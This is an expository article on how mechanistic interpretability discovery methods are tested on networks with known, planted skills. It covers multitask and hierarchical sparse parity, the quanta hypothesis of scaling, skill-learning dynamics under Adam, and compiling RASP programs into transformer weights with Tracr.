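# Testing mechanism discovery on neural networks with known, planted skills

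## Why discovery methods are tested on networks with known skills

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the internal parts of a trained neural network to learn how it computes its output. Much of this work starts with a chosen behaviour, such as adding two numbers, and looks for the parts responsible. A smaller line of work tries to list a network's mechanisms without starting from a chosen behaviour. A mechanism here is a part of the computation that does one job and that the network uses on only some inputs. A procedure that returns a list of mechanisms is called a discovery method, and it is unsupervised if nobody names a behaviour for it to explain.

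A discovery method's output is hard to check without a list of the network's actual skills. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran an unsupervised method on the smallest model in Pythia, a family of open language models. They took 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model predicted confidently and correctly, and sorted them into 400 clusters, hoping that each would correspond to one skill. One cluster held continuations of number sequences. Most clusters each grouped predictions of a single token, usually for a coherent reason. The researchers read through the clusters and judged that many, though not all, showed some coherent behaviour. But they had no such list to compare the clusters with, and couldn't know in advance how many clusters to ask for. More recent methods return longer lists. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*,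 Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used adversarial parameter decomposition, which writes a network's weights as a sum of simple pieces, and got about 10,000 active pieces from a small language model.

Looking sensible is weak evidence that a list is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found with the standard analysis that parts of its brain predicted the emotions in the pictures. The paper collects similar results from interpretability, where several kinds of method give plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and so have learned nothing. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on real language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary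 network that rewrites a model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Sparse autoencoders with key parts held at or near random values scored 0.87 on an automated test of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

Reproducing the network's output does not show that a decomposition is correct either. Bushnaq and colleagues give a counterexample in which each training input gets its own set of weights, invented to produce the right output on that input and treated as the only component in use there. This decomposition matches the network perfectly on the training data, but it is a lookup table that anyone could build without examining the network's internals.

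To test discovery methods, researchers build cases where they know the answer beforehand. A testbed is a dataset, a network or both, built for this purpose. A planted skill is a computation that the builder put into the testbed. Recovery is agreement between a discovery method's output and the planted skill.

### The basic terms

A network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Together they are denoted θ, and f_θ is the function the network computes. For an input x with correct answer y, the loss L(f_θ(x), y) measures how bad the network's answer is. Training lowers the average loss over many samples, but one can also compute the loss and its gradient, ∇_θ L(f_θ(x), y), on a single sample. The gradient has one entry per parameter, which is the rate at which the loss on that sample changes with that parameter. Michaud and colleagues cluster samples by their gradients,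 reasoning that samples that rely on the same part of the network should have similar gradients there. They describe this as a crude proxy.

A network's parameters stay fixed from one input to the next, but its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to its output, change. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to an average value, to see how the output changes. Activation patching replaces the activation with one from a different input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that reads "the capital of France is" while a researcher inserts activations from "the capital of Italy is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the patched component matters to how the model handles the difference between the prompts. The experiment does not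 test how the model handles what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

One can draw a network as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that carries out a given behaviour. Its faithfulness is how well it reproduces the full network's output when a researcher replaces everything outside it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, compute this as

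(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the margin by which the output favours the correct answer over a chosen wrong one, C is the circuit, G is the full network, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full network, and 0 means that it does no better than the ablated one. The score can fall outside that range.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations, often a single direction, that predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal bearing on it. Superposition means representing more features than the space has dimensions. A 100-dimensional space has room for only 100 mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that stores 3,000 features in it has to let them overlap, and a single neuron then responds to several unrelated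 things. If networks do this, the parts worth listing are not the individual neurons, and some method has to search for them. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Asking which part of a network produces a named behaviour is different from asking what parts the network has, though the same tools often serve for both. Sharkey and colleagues draw roughly this distinction when they separate finding components for given roles from finding the roles of components. Circuit discovery usually starts with a person who defines a task and assembles examples of it, so it answers the first question. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that it might be worth learning the division into tasks as well, rather than assuming it.

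An experiment by Rai and colleagues shows how different the questions can be. They tested an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks, addition and entity binding (given a list of which object is in which box, name the object in box D). The addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on entity binding and 0.12 on addition, so the model evidently handles the two tasks differently. When they ran the same discovery procedure on an equal mix of examples from both tasks, it returned a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Of that circuit's edges, 28% appeared in both original circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

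Someone with only the mixed dataset and those scores would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms. High faithfulness shows that a circuit is enough for the examples at hand, but not how many separate mechanisms it contains. Rai and colleagues therefore group the examples first, find a circuit for each group, and treat the groups as hypotheses to test.

The opposite confusion is also possible. Michaud and colleagues point out that their clusters are examples of skills and do not explain how the model carries them out, so a method can produce a good list of skills without finding any of the circuits.

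The two questions need different answer keys. For a named behaviour, the key is a set of components and edges, while for an unsupervised method it must include the number of mechanisms and the inputs on which each is used. A testbed with only one of these keys can be used to score only one kind of answer.

### Where the known answer can sit

The builder can plant skills in the training data by composing a task from separate parts. The standard case is multitask sparse parity, in which control bits select which small subset of the other bits the network must sum modulo 2. The builder then knows how many skills the task requires, how often each one occurs, and which one each sample needs. But the trained network may not have a separate mechanism for each skill. It may fail to learn the rarer skills, or use the same mechanism for two skills it has learned. If a discovery method then merges those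 two skills, it describes the network correctly but is scored as wrong against the list of planted skills.

The alternative is to plant a known circuit in the weights. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) know of no established way to get unique or provably correct circuits for real transformers, the type of network behind current language models, so *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* relies on transformers whose circuits come from a written program. The Tracr compiler turns such a program directly into weights. The InterpBench collection trains new networks to keep the program's circuit while making their weights look more like those of ordinary models. The builder therefore knows which components perform the task, which planting a skill in the training data cannot show. It remains uncertain how closely these networks resemble ones that learned their own solutions. InterpBench also pairs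 each network with one task, so its circuits are better suited to testing methods that explain a named behaviour than methods that identify a network's parts.

It is possible to do without a trained network altogether and generate synthetic activations. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each artificial activation x by adding up a few of them:

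x = Σ b_i · c_i · f_i

Here f_i is a planted direction, b_i is 1 if that feature is on and 0 if it is off, and c_i is its strength. About 20 features are on at a time. The builder knows every feature and when it was active, which is more than the other two kinds of testbed provide. This knowledge can also be used to test the scores that evaluate discovery methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a synthetic set of 16,384 features to check whether popular quality scores track true quality, which nobody can compute on a real model. Synthetic activations assume superposition, and nothing is computed from their features. They can therefore show whether a method finds representations, but not whether it finds mechanisms.

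### What a failure shows, and what a pass shows

A failure on a testbed is fairly strong evidence against a method, because the planted case is small and clean, and its builder has often arranged it to suit the method. Korznikov and colleagues gave their autoencoders a dictionary of exactly the right size and the correct average number of active features, so a bad result could not be blamed on either setting. Three of the four designs still missed nearly all the features. There is little reason to trust a method that fails under those conditions when the number of features is unknown.

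This inference holds only if the network actually contains the planted skill, since a method cannot find a skill that isn't there. The testbed must also be easier than a language model in the respects that matter to the method. Compiled transformers may not meet this second condition, because a method that exploits regularities in the weights of trained networks might do badly on a compiled transformer and reasonably well elsewhere.

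A pass is weaker evidence, because it shows that the method can work when the planted assumptions hold, and the builder chose those assumptions. For example, Michaud and colleagues cluster samples by skill. They call a sample monogenic if its prediction depends on one skill and polygenic if it depends on several, by analogy with genetic traits. Every sample in multitask sparse parity is monogenic, so each has one correct cluster. In language models, they found that the loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes. If models learn discrete skills, this suggests that most tokens are polygenic, and the researchers call the one-skill assumption behind their clustering "likely unrealistic". A method could therefore cluster sparse parity samples perfectly and still have no sensible way to cluster most ordinary text.

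The difficulty of the test matters too. According to Korznikov and colleagues, earlier synthetic tests of sparse autoencoders typically used dictionaries about twice as large as the number of dimensions. In practice, dictionaries are more like 32 to 256 times as large. Sharkey and colleagues worry more broadly that a field focused on small toy models will reward methods that do not generalise to the settings that matter for safety. Passing a test is stronger evidence if the testbed departs from the method's assumptions or if rival methods fail on it, but the results still depend on what the builder put in, however many tests a method passes.

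Testbeds cannot resolve a more basic doubt about whether networks other than toys have true mechanisms at all. Bushnaq and colleagues list the properties that would make a set of weight components strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, but note in a footnote that one would first have to accept, philosophically, that non-toy networks have them. Their method assumes that different parts of a network do different things on different inputs. Without that, they say, there would be no separable units to find. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) likewise describes the field as guided by a belief that networks have a mechanistic description that people can understand. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete underneath.

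*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that large networks often have several pathways that could each produce the same behaviour, so incompatible explanations can fit equally well. A language model may therefore have several acceptable lists of mechanisms, or none. A testbed has an intended list because its builders specified one, so finding that list is no evidence that a language model has a single correct list.

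Researchers first plant skills in a network, through the training data or in a transformer's weights, and check that the finished network contains them. They then choose a score to suit the method's output, since a list of clusters and a set of edges need different comparisons with the planted skills. This lets them measure how well the skills are recovered by methods that group examples, split up weights, trace circuits or learn dictionaries of features. Only then can they test whether a verdict reached on a testbed also holds on a pretrained language model.

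## Planting skills in the training data: sparse parity and its variants

A builder who wants to plant a skill through the training data needs a task that a network can solve only by learning that skill. Sparse parity is a common choice. Each input is a string of n random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The builder fixes k of the n positions in advance. The correct answer is the parity of the bits in those positions, which is 0 if an even number of them are 1, and 1 if an odd number are. Training supplies only the strings and the answers, so the network has to find the right positions.

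A guess that is almost right earns nothing. Suppose the positions are 2, 7 and 9, and a learner tries the parity of bits 2 and 7. The guess is wrong whenever bit 9 is 1, which happens half the time, so it does no better than a coin toss. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, give the general rule. If the bits are +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1, the parity of a subset S is the product of its bits, χ_S(x), and over random inputs

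average of χ_S(x) · χ_S′(x) = 1 if S′ = S, and 0 otherwise

All the wrong subsets score the same, so a learner that can only check how well its guesses correlate with the answers needs on the order of n^k checks. With n = 100 and k = 3, there are 161,700 possible subsets.

Networks nevertheless learn parities when k is small. Barak and colleagues trained a wide range of architectures on strings of up to 30 bits with k up to 4, and all of them could solve the task. In almost all of them, the error stayed flat for a long time and then dropped quickly. According to the paper's analysis, the gradient slightly favours the correct bits from the start, and training amplifies this advantage long before the loss drops. Random search does not explain the flat stretch, because some lucky searches would have finished unusually early, and none of a million runs did.

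### Multitask sparse parity

A single parity provides only one skill, and testing whether a discovery method can tell skills apart requires several, so Michaud and colleagues put many parities into one dataset. Each input has n_tasks control bits, one per skill, followed by n task bits. The builder chooses n_tasks and draws a random subset S_i of k task-bit positions for each skill i. Exactly one control bit is on in each input, and if it is bit i, the answer is the parity of the task bits in S_i.

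Suppose a task has three skills, eight task bits and k = 2, with S_1 = {1, 4}, S_2 = {2, 7} and S_3 = {4, 6}. In the input 010 11001010, control bit 2 is on, so only task bits 2 and 7 matter. Both are 1, so their sum is even and the answer is 0. Flipping task bit 7 would change the answer to 1, but flipping task bit 5 would have no effect. With control bits 100, the same task bits would give the answer 1, because task bit 1 is 1 and task bit 4 is 0.

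The task bits are uniformly random, but the skills differ in frequency. Control bit i is on with probability

p_i = i^−(α+1) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A larger α concentrates the data on the first few skills.

Sparse parity is convenient for planting skills. Every skill is the same operation on the same number of bits, so frequency is the only planned difference between them. The network does no better than chance on a skill until it has found all of that skill's bits. The skill also can't be identified from the answer, because half of each skill's samples have the answer 0 and half have the answer 1. The single-token clusters from Pythia are harder to judge, because their members might share only an output.

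The control bits are a weakness, though, because they directly identify the skill. The samples can be sorted perfectly by reading the first part of the input and ignoring the network. Gradient-based methods partly share this problem, because the gradient of a first-layer weight attached to a control bit is zero whenever that bit is off, so the gradients can also reveal the skill.

### The quanta hypothesis

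Michaud and colleagues designed the task to illustrate a hypothesis about why networks improve smoothly with scale while particular abilities seem to appear suddenly. The hypothesis has three parts. A network must learn discrete units, called quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. The frequencies at which the quanta are used follow a power law.

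A short calculation connects these assumptions to smooth scaling. Suppose that each sample depends on one skill and that every missing skill adds the same amount of loss on its own samples. A network that has learned the n most frequent skills then has an excess loss proportional to the total frequency of the rest:

Σ_{i>n} i^−(α+1) ≈ n^−α / α

The loss falls as n to the power −α, where n is the number of skills learned, although the network learns each skill in one jump. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to network size, and the loss falls as size to the power −α. If the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, the loss falls as the number of training steps to the power −α/(α+1).

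The sum over skills is valid only if every sample is monogenic, meaning that it depends on one skill. If a sample is polygenic, meaning that it depends on several, and the network acquires those skills at different points, the loss on it falls in several stages or so gradually that no stage stands out. The shape of a sample's loss curve is therefore a clue to whether it is monogenic or polygenic, which Michaud and colleagues treat as ends of a spectrum. The clue is weak in language models, because Michaud and colleagues had one training run per model size and note that an apparently sharp drop could be noise. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) adds to this concern by finding that abilities arise sharply in the Pythia models, but at random across seeds and training steps.

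### What training shows

The main 2023 experiments used 500 skills, n = 100, k = 3 and α = 0.4, so each input had 600 bits. The most frequent skill made up about 35% of the samples and the rarest about one in 17,000. The networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons with the ReLU activation, which passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Michaud and colleagues trained them for 200,000 steps with the Adam optimizer on fresh batches of 20,000 samples, so a typical batch held almost 7,000 examples of the most frequent skill and about one of the rarest.

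The loss on each skill stayed on a plateau and then dropped, at a different time for each skill, while the average loss over all the skills fell smoothly. The same pattern appeared across network sizes and, in separate runs, across training sets of 10,000 to 5 million samples, with a network learning a given skill only above a rough threshold. Frequent skills generally came first. The results for network size were noisier than those for data, possibly because a network's random starting weights affect which skills it learns.

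The theory was right in outline, but its exponents were somewhat off. The researchers counted a skill as learned once its loss fell below 0.1 bits. The number of steps this took was proportional to the skill's frequency to the power −0.81, rather than the expected −1, so a skill ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as long to learn instead of ten. The mean loss also fell faster than predicted, as steps to the power −0.45 instead of −0.29. The faster learning of rare skills can account for only part of this gap, since putting 0.81 into the calculation above gives an exponent of about −0.35. Some of the remainder may come from the finite list of skills, which leaves less and less loss to remove as the network nears the end of it.

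Data scaling also departed from the theory, particularly for small α. The researchers suspect this happened because they stopped training when the average test loss was lowest, before the network had learned some of the skills. When they also counted the skills learned after that point, the number learned grew with the amount of data roughly in line with the theory.

### Why skills appear suddenly, and why rare ones come early

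The quanta hypothesis assumes sudden learning without deriving it from training. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) derives it for a simplified model. The paper represents each skill as a function that returns the parity (+1 or −1) on that skill's samples and 0 on all others. No two of these functions are nonzero on the same input, so correlating a network's output with a skill's function measures how much of that skill the network has learned.

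Their model has these functions built in, and multiplies each one by the product of two trainable numbers, a_k and b_k. The product mimics the two layers of a network. While both numbers are small, learning is slow, because the gradient of each is proportional to the other. As one grows it speeds up the other, and growth levels off only when the skill is nearly complete. The learned fraction r_k of skill k follows an S-shaped curve,

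r_k(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/r_k(0) − 1) · e^(−c·p_k·t))

where t is training time and c is a constant that includes the learning rate. Frequency enters only through the product p_k·t, so a skill half as frequent traces the same curve at half the speed.

Real networks have no ready-made parity functions, so they must first find the right bits. Nam and colleagues account for this with one more constant, which slows learning in their model by a factor of 22. They fitted the constant on a network trained on a single skill, and the model then predicted when a two-layer network would learn each of five skills. From similar one-skill fits, they estimated that learning a skill takes about 800 samples and four hidden neurons. A transformer trained on the same kind of task also began learning each skill after a time inversely proportional to the skill's frequency.

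The model matches the networks well at the onset of learning and less well afterwards. Networks took longer than the model to finish learning a skill, because several neurons contribute to it and some lag behind. Narrow networks sometimes learned a rare skill and missed a more frequent one, which can't happen in the model. The model also has the parities built in, so it can't explain how a network finds them.

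It does not explain the exponent of −0.81 either. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trace departures of this kind to the optimizer. They trained a small network with Adam on two independent parities, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rare skill took only about twice as long to learn as the frequent one, and it began to improve rapidly just as the network finished learning the frequent one. They call this the domino effect.

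The explanation is easiest to see in sign gradient descent, a special case of Adam. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, so a skill with a tenth of the frequency gets a tenth of the change, and learning time scales as 1/p. Sign gradient descent changes every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only for the direction. Until the network has learned the frequent skill, that skill's larger gradient determines the direction for nearly every weight. That gradient then vanishes, and the rare skill receives full-sized steps. In a simplified model of two skills, the network then learns the rare one after a fixed delay, however rare it is. Adam with its usual settings behaves somewhere between plain and sign gradient descent, which fits an exponent closer to zero than to −1.

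Liu and colleagues also repeated the 500-skill experiment with several Adam settings, and the scaling exponents changed with the settings. So skills that are unrelated in the data can still affect each other through the optimizer. A builder who reports the skill frequencies but not the optimizer leaves out part of what determines which skills the network contains.

### Skills that build on other skills

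In multitask sparse parity, no skill helps with any other. Michaud and colleagues listed this independence as a limitation of their theory and suggested that real skills might form a hierarchy. Liu and colleagues tried a small case in which a network had to compute the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four bits. The network started to learn the four-bit parity right after learning the two smaller ones. When the researchers replaced the third task with the parity of four unrelated bits, the network learned the new task much later, so it had evidently made some use of the smaller parities in the original case.

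Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, built a full testbed on this idea, compositional multitask sparse parity. Here the subsets S_i cannot overlap, and several control bits can now be on at once. The answer is then the parity of all the bits in the chosen subsets. In the worked example above, if control bits 1 and 2 are on, the answer is the parity of task bits 1, 2, 4 and 7. These are 1, 1, 0 and 1, so the answer is 1. Adding the answers of the two separate skills, 1 and 0, gives the same result. Samples with one control bit on are called atomic, and those with more than one are called composite.

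The main experiment had four skills of four bits each among 64 task bits, and one composite task that used all four skills. The researchers trained 40 networks with two hidden layers on equal shares of the four atomic tasks and the composite. Of these, 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion samples, most of them in fewer than 200 million. The researchers then trained 40 networks on the composite task alone. None learned it within 2 billion samples, even though all the samples were now composite, up from one in five.

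Their explanation is that the composite is hard to learn on its own, but a network that has already computed the four atomic parities in its first layer only needs the parity of those four values. The composite is a parity of 16 bits, and 64 positions contain about 490 trillion subsets of that size, compared with 635,376 subsets of size four. Depth helped, which fits this explanation. With a single hidden layer, 19 of 40 networks learned the composite, and 16 of 40 did when the researchers widened that layer to match the deeper network's parameter count. Both kinds of shallow network were also slower, but they still did better than networks trained on the composite alone, so the atomic tasks must also help in some way other than letting one layer build on another's results. The researchers call the task fairly contrived and do not claim that effects this strong occur in ordinary training.

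For composite samples, unlike atomic ones, the training data alone do not determine which mechanisms a discovery method should return. If the network reuses the four atomic parities, the correct description of a composite sample lists four shared mechanisms and a fifth that combines them. If it computes the answer another way, the correct description is different.

### Hierarchies joined by NAND

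Combining parities by parity has a drawback, because the result is just a larger parity and keeps no trace of the order in which its parts were joined. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, avoid this in hierarchical sparse parity. The builder arranges the skills in trees. Each node v has its own small subset of bits and a local parity z_v. A node at the root of a tree returns its local parity, and every other node returns

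y_v = NAND(y_parent, z_v)

NAND gives 0 if both its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. With NAND the grouping matters, so moving a local parity to a different depth generally changes the answer. If skill 2 in the worked example were the child of skill 1, the parent's value would be 1 and the local parity 0, so the answer would be 1. The network receives the bits, an arbitrary label for the node in question and the correct answer, but no information about the tree.

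NAND also lets a network lower its loss by learning only some parts of a task. In a parity of parities, a network that has learned all the parts but one still does no better than chance. The NAND of two random bits is 1 three-quarters of the time, and a network that has learned only this has a loss of about 0.81 bits. If it then learns one of the inputs, the answer is certain when that input is 0 and equally likely to be 0 or 1 when that input is 1. Each case occurs half the time, so the average loss is 0.5 bits. It falls to zero when the network learns the other input.

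Minniti and colleagues looked for this staircase in a network trained on 32 tasks. Each task combined one private bit with a three-bit parity shared with seven other tasks. In the task they show, the network learned the private part at around step 750 and the shared part at around step 12,550, and the loss stayed near half a bit in between. This result comes from a single run, and they caution that seeing the predicted levels does not show that the network internally computes the two parts separately.

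For comparison, they trained a network on 64 independent two-bit parities with frequencies proportional to 1/rank. Again the network learned each skill abruptly while the average fell smoothly. The drop in the average was 22.6 times as broad as the typical drop for a single skill. More frequent skills tended to come earlier, with a Spearman rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time, where −1 would mean that the order followed frequency exactly. Four repeat runs, with new starting weights or a new assignment of frequencies to skills, gave correlations between −0.63 and −0.77. So frequency leaves a good deal of the order unexplained, even when the skills are equally complex.

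In a hierarchy of skills, the frequency of each skill in the data can change the order in which a network learns them. Minniti and colleagues used two-level trees and varied the ratio of child-node to parent-node examples while keeping the functions the same. In 96 cases at a ratio of 1.1, the network never learned a child before its parent. It did so in 7 cases at a ratio of 2 and in 73 at a ratio of 5. Learning the child first suggests that the network found a shortcut to the child's answer instead of building on the parent, so it may not use the planted tree.

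### Choices that make a testbed harder

The number of skills is one of the settings that determine how demanding the test is. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses only three, with 12 task bits and networks of 16 to 256 hidden neurons. The paper is about counting features, and a small known set of skills limits how many meaningful features there can be. But three is an easy case for a method that must work out the number of mechanisms by itself. With 500 skills, a wrong guess about the number forces the method to merge or split many of them.

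When skill frequencies fall steeply, a random sample contains few examples of the rare skills. With 500 skills and α = 0.4, a set of 10,000 random samples contains on average fewer than five examples of each skill beyond about the 107th. A method that groups samples has very little data on these skills, and the network may not have learned the rarest of them at all. Making all skills equally frequent would remove both problems, but it would also remove the imbalance that makes the task resemble natural data.

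Overlap between subsets matters most to methods that look for separate weights for each skill. In the 500-skill version, each task bit belongs to 15 skills on average, so the weights that read it may serve many of them. Non-overlapping subsets make the skills easier to separate, but they require at least k task bits per skill. Random drawing can also give two skills the same subset, which makes them the same computation under different names. Drawing 500 three-bit subsets independently from 100 bits produces about 0.8 identical pairs on average. Minniti and colleagues reject any subset that has already been drawn.

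Samples that need several skills have no single correct group. Testing whether a method can describe such samples requires composite or hierarchical tasks, and whoever builds those tasks must decide what counts as a separate mechanism.

A network's width affects both which skills it learns and how they share neurons. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied the first effect with a mixture of 32 regression tasks. In their simplified linear setting, the best network with N hidden units keeps the N features that rank highest when the task's frequency is multiplied by the feature's contribution to that task. In one experiment, they withheld a rare task for 1,280 steps at a time. Narrow networks learned a little of it at each appearance but lost it before the next, because updates for common tasks overwrote it. Wider networks retained what they had learned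 and added to it. Although these tasks were not parities, anyone who plants rare skills in a narrow network should expect it to fail to learn some of them.

A narrow network has little room to keep the surviving skills separate. If each skill needs about four neurons, as Nam and colleagues estimated for their five-skill task, 500 skills would need 2,000 neurons, but the widest networks in the 2023 experiments had 500. A network of that size that learned most of its skills would have to use the same neurons for several of them. A wider network could keep its skills separate, but it might not. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark often found unrelated skills entangled in networks trained on only a handful of skills.

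## Building a known circuit into a transformer's weights: Tracr and InterpBench

Training on sparse parity determines what a network has to compute, but not which weights compute it. To control both, researchers can write the mechanism as a program and then produce weights that implement it. They have mostly done this with transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, called the residual stream, at each position of the input sequence. Its components read from this vector and add their results to it. An attention head moves information between positions by taking a weighted average over them. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately and can approximate almost any function of the vector there. Each layer has one or more attention heads followed by an MLP.

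### Writing a transformer as a program

Gail Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) in 2021 as a programming language whose operations match these components. Its main variables are sequences with one value per position. Two of them are built in: *tokens* holds the input, and *indices* holds the position numbers, counted from 0. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, use a three-line program called frac_prevs as their main example. At each position, it computes what fraction of the tokens so far, including the current one, are "x":

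```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Suppose the input is x a c x. The first line is an element-wise operation, which applies a function to each position separately, and it gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second line uses *select*, which compares every position with every other and marks the pairs that meet a condition. Here the condition picks out, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The result is a grid of zeros and ones called a selector, with one row for each position:

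```
1 0 0 0
1 1 0 0
1 1 1 0
1 1 1 1
```

The third line uses *aggregate*, which averages a sequence over the marked positions in each row. The program outputs the resulting averages of is_x: 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

Element-wise operations correspond roughly to MLPs. A selector corresponds to a head's attention pattern, and a select followed by an aggregate corresponds to the whole head.

RASP can't express everything that a transformer does. A RASP program returns a definite value at each position, whereas a language model returns a probability for every possible next token, and many of its components only make some tokens more or less likely. A selector also either fully includes a position or leaves it out. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) compile a different language, PSL, in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*. PSL programs are lists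 of rules of the form "if this condition holds, take this action". PSL can express any computation, which RASP cannot, and the function of every weight in the compiled network is known. But the network is a modified transformer with only attention layers, so it is less similar to the models that most discovery methods target.

### How Tracr turns the program into weights

Tracr first turns the program into a graph whose nodes are operations and whose edges show which operation uses which result. In the example, is_x depends on *tokens*, and frac_prevs depends on is_x and *indices*.

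Tracr then lists the values each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are finite. The list includes every value that can occur and may include some that never do. Tracr needs this list to decide how to store a categorical variable, such as the identity of a token. Such a variable gets one dimension per possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the others. A numerical variable needs only one dimension, which holds its value.

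Next, Tracr translates each operation into a component. An element-wise operation becomes an MLP, which works as a lookup table if its inputs and outputs are categorical and as a piecewise linear approximation if they are numerical. A select and its aggregate become an attention head. If x is a matrix with one row per position, the head computes

softmax(x · W_QK · xᵀ) · x · W_OV

Tracr builds W_QK from the selector, because W_QK determines how much each position attends to the others. It builds W_OV from the aggregate, because W_OV determines what the head copies from those positions and where it writes the result.

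The softmax function never gives a weight of exactly zero, so Tracr approximates the selector's zeros. It gives marked pairs a score of 1 and unmarked pairs a score of 0, then multiplies all scores by 100. Softmax weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the marked positions share practically all the attention equally. In the third row of the grid above, each of the three marked positions gets a weight of almost exactly 1/3.

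Softmax weights must add up to 1, so the head has to attend somewhere even when the selector marks no positions in a row. Tracr therefore requires every input to start with a beginning-of-sequence token and gives it a score of 50 after scaling. This is far above the score of an unmarked position and far below that of a marked one, so the head attends to this token only if the selector has marked nothing in that row.

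Tracr then assigns the components to layers. Each component must come after everything it depends on, so the longest path from the input to a component limits how early it can go. Tracr uses simple rules to combine components that can run in parallel. The result is always correct but sometimes has more layers than necessary.

The compiler then gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, which are perpendicular to every other variable's and reserved for that variable throughout the network. Finally, it merges the parallel components in each layer and writes out the weight matrices.

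For frac_prevs, the result is a two-layer transformer with 14 dimensions in its residual stream. Twelve hold the input, including the token and its position, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. The first layer's attention does nothing, because is_x needs only an MLP and a layer always starts with attention. The first layer's MLP computes is_x, the second layer's attention head computes frac_prevs, and the second layer's MLP does nothing.

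The known circuit therefore consists of one MLP, one head, and the connections the program requires. The MLP reads the tokens, and the head uses the positions to determine where to attend, averages the MLP's output, and passes the result to the network's output. If a discovery method returns any other circuit, its result is wrong.

The circuit's components do not always match the program's lines one for one. Tracr can merge consecutive element-wise operations into a single MLP, while a single RASP operation can require two components. For example, *selector_width*, which counts the marked positions in each row of a selector, uses an attention head followed by an MLP. The head attends equally to the w marked positions and the beginning token, and copies a 1 from the beginning token and a 0 from the others. The average is 1/(1+w), from which the MLP recovers w. A sorting program that Lindner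 and colleagues compiled uses this operation to count how many tokens are less than or equal to each token, which gives that token's position in the sorted sequence. A second head then moves the tokens into place.

### How compiled models differ from trained ones

Compiled models look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero. Nothing is in superposition, because each variable has its own dimensions. The variables also line up with the axes of the residual stream, so one can often follow the computation by reading the activations. Categorical variables take up many dimensions, and a variable keeps its dimensions even in layers that don't use it. Attention is nearly all-or-nothing. Some layers contain components that do nothing, as in frac_prevs. Tracr's transformers also lack layer normalisation, the rescaling that ordinary transformers apply to the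 residual stream before each component reads it.

A method could exploit these features, so Lindner and colleagues treat success on compiled models as a minimum requirement. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) argue in *TracrBench* that any method that can interpret trained transformers should also work on compiled ones. Lindner and colleagues, however, allow for methods that depend on features only trained models have.

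Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by compressing the residual stream. They had every component read and write through a single matrix W, which maps the original residual stream to one with fewer dimensions. They froze all other weights and trained W to minimise the sum of two losses. The first measured the difference between the compressed and original models' final outputs, and the second measured the difference between their outputs at every layer.

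Compressing the frac_prevs model from 14 dimensions to six barely reduced its accuracy. In a version with eight dimensions, the variables that matter for the task mostly kept their own dimensions. The compression dropped the tokens other than "x", which the task doesn't need, and stored the position variables in overlapping directions. Researchers had already seen this kind of superposition in simpler toy networks.

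The compressed version of the sorting program sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The original stores each token's target position as a categorical variable, with one dimension per position, while the compressed model seems to store it as a single number. The program's annotations therefore no longer described the network exactly, even though the researchers had trained only one matrix and penalised differences at every layer.

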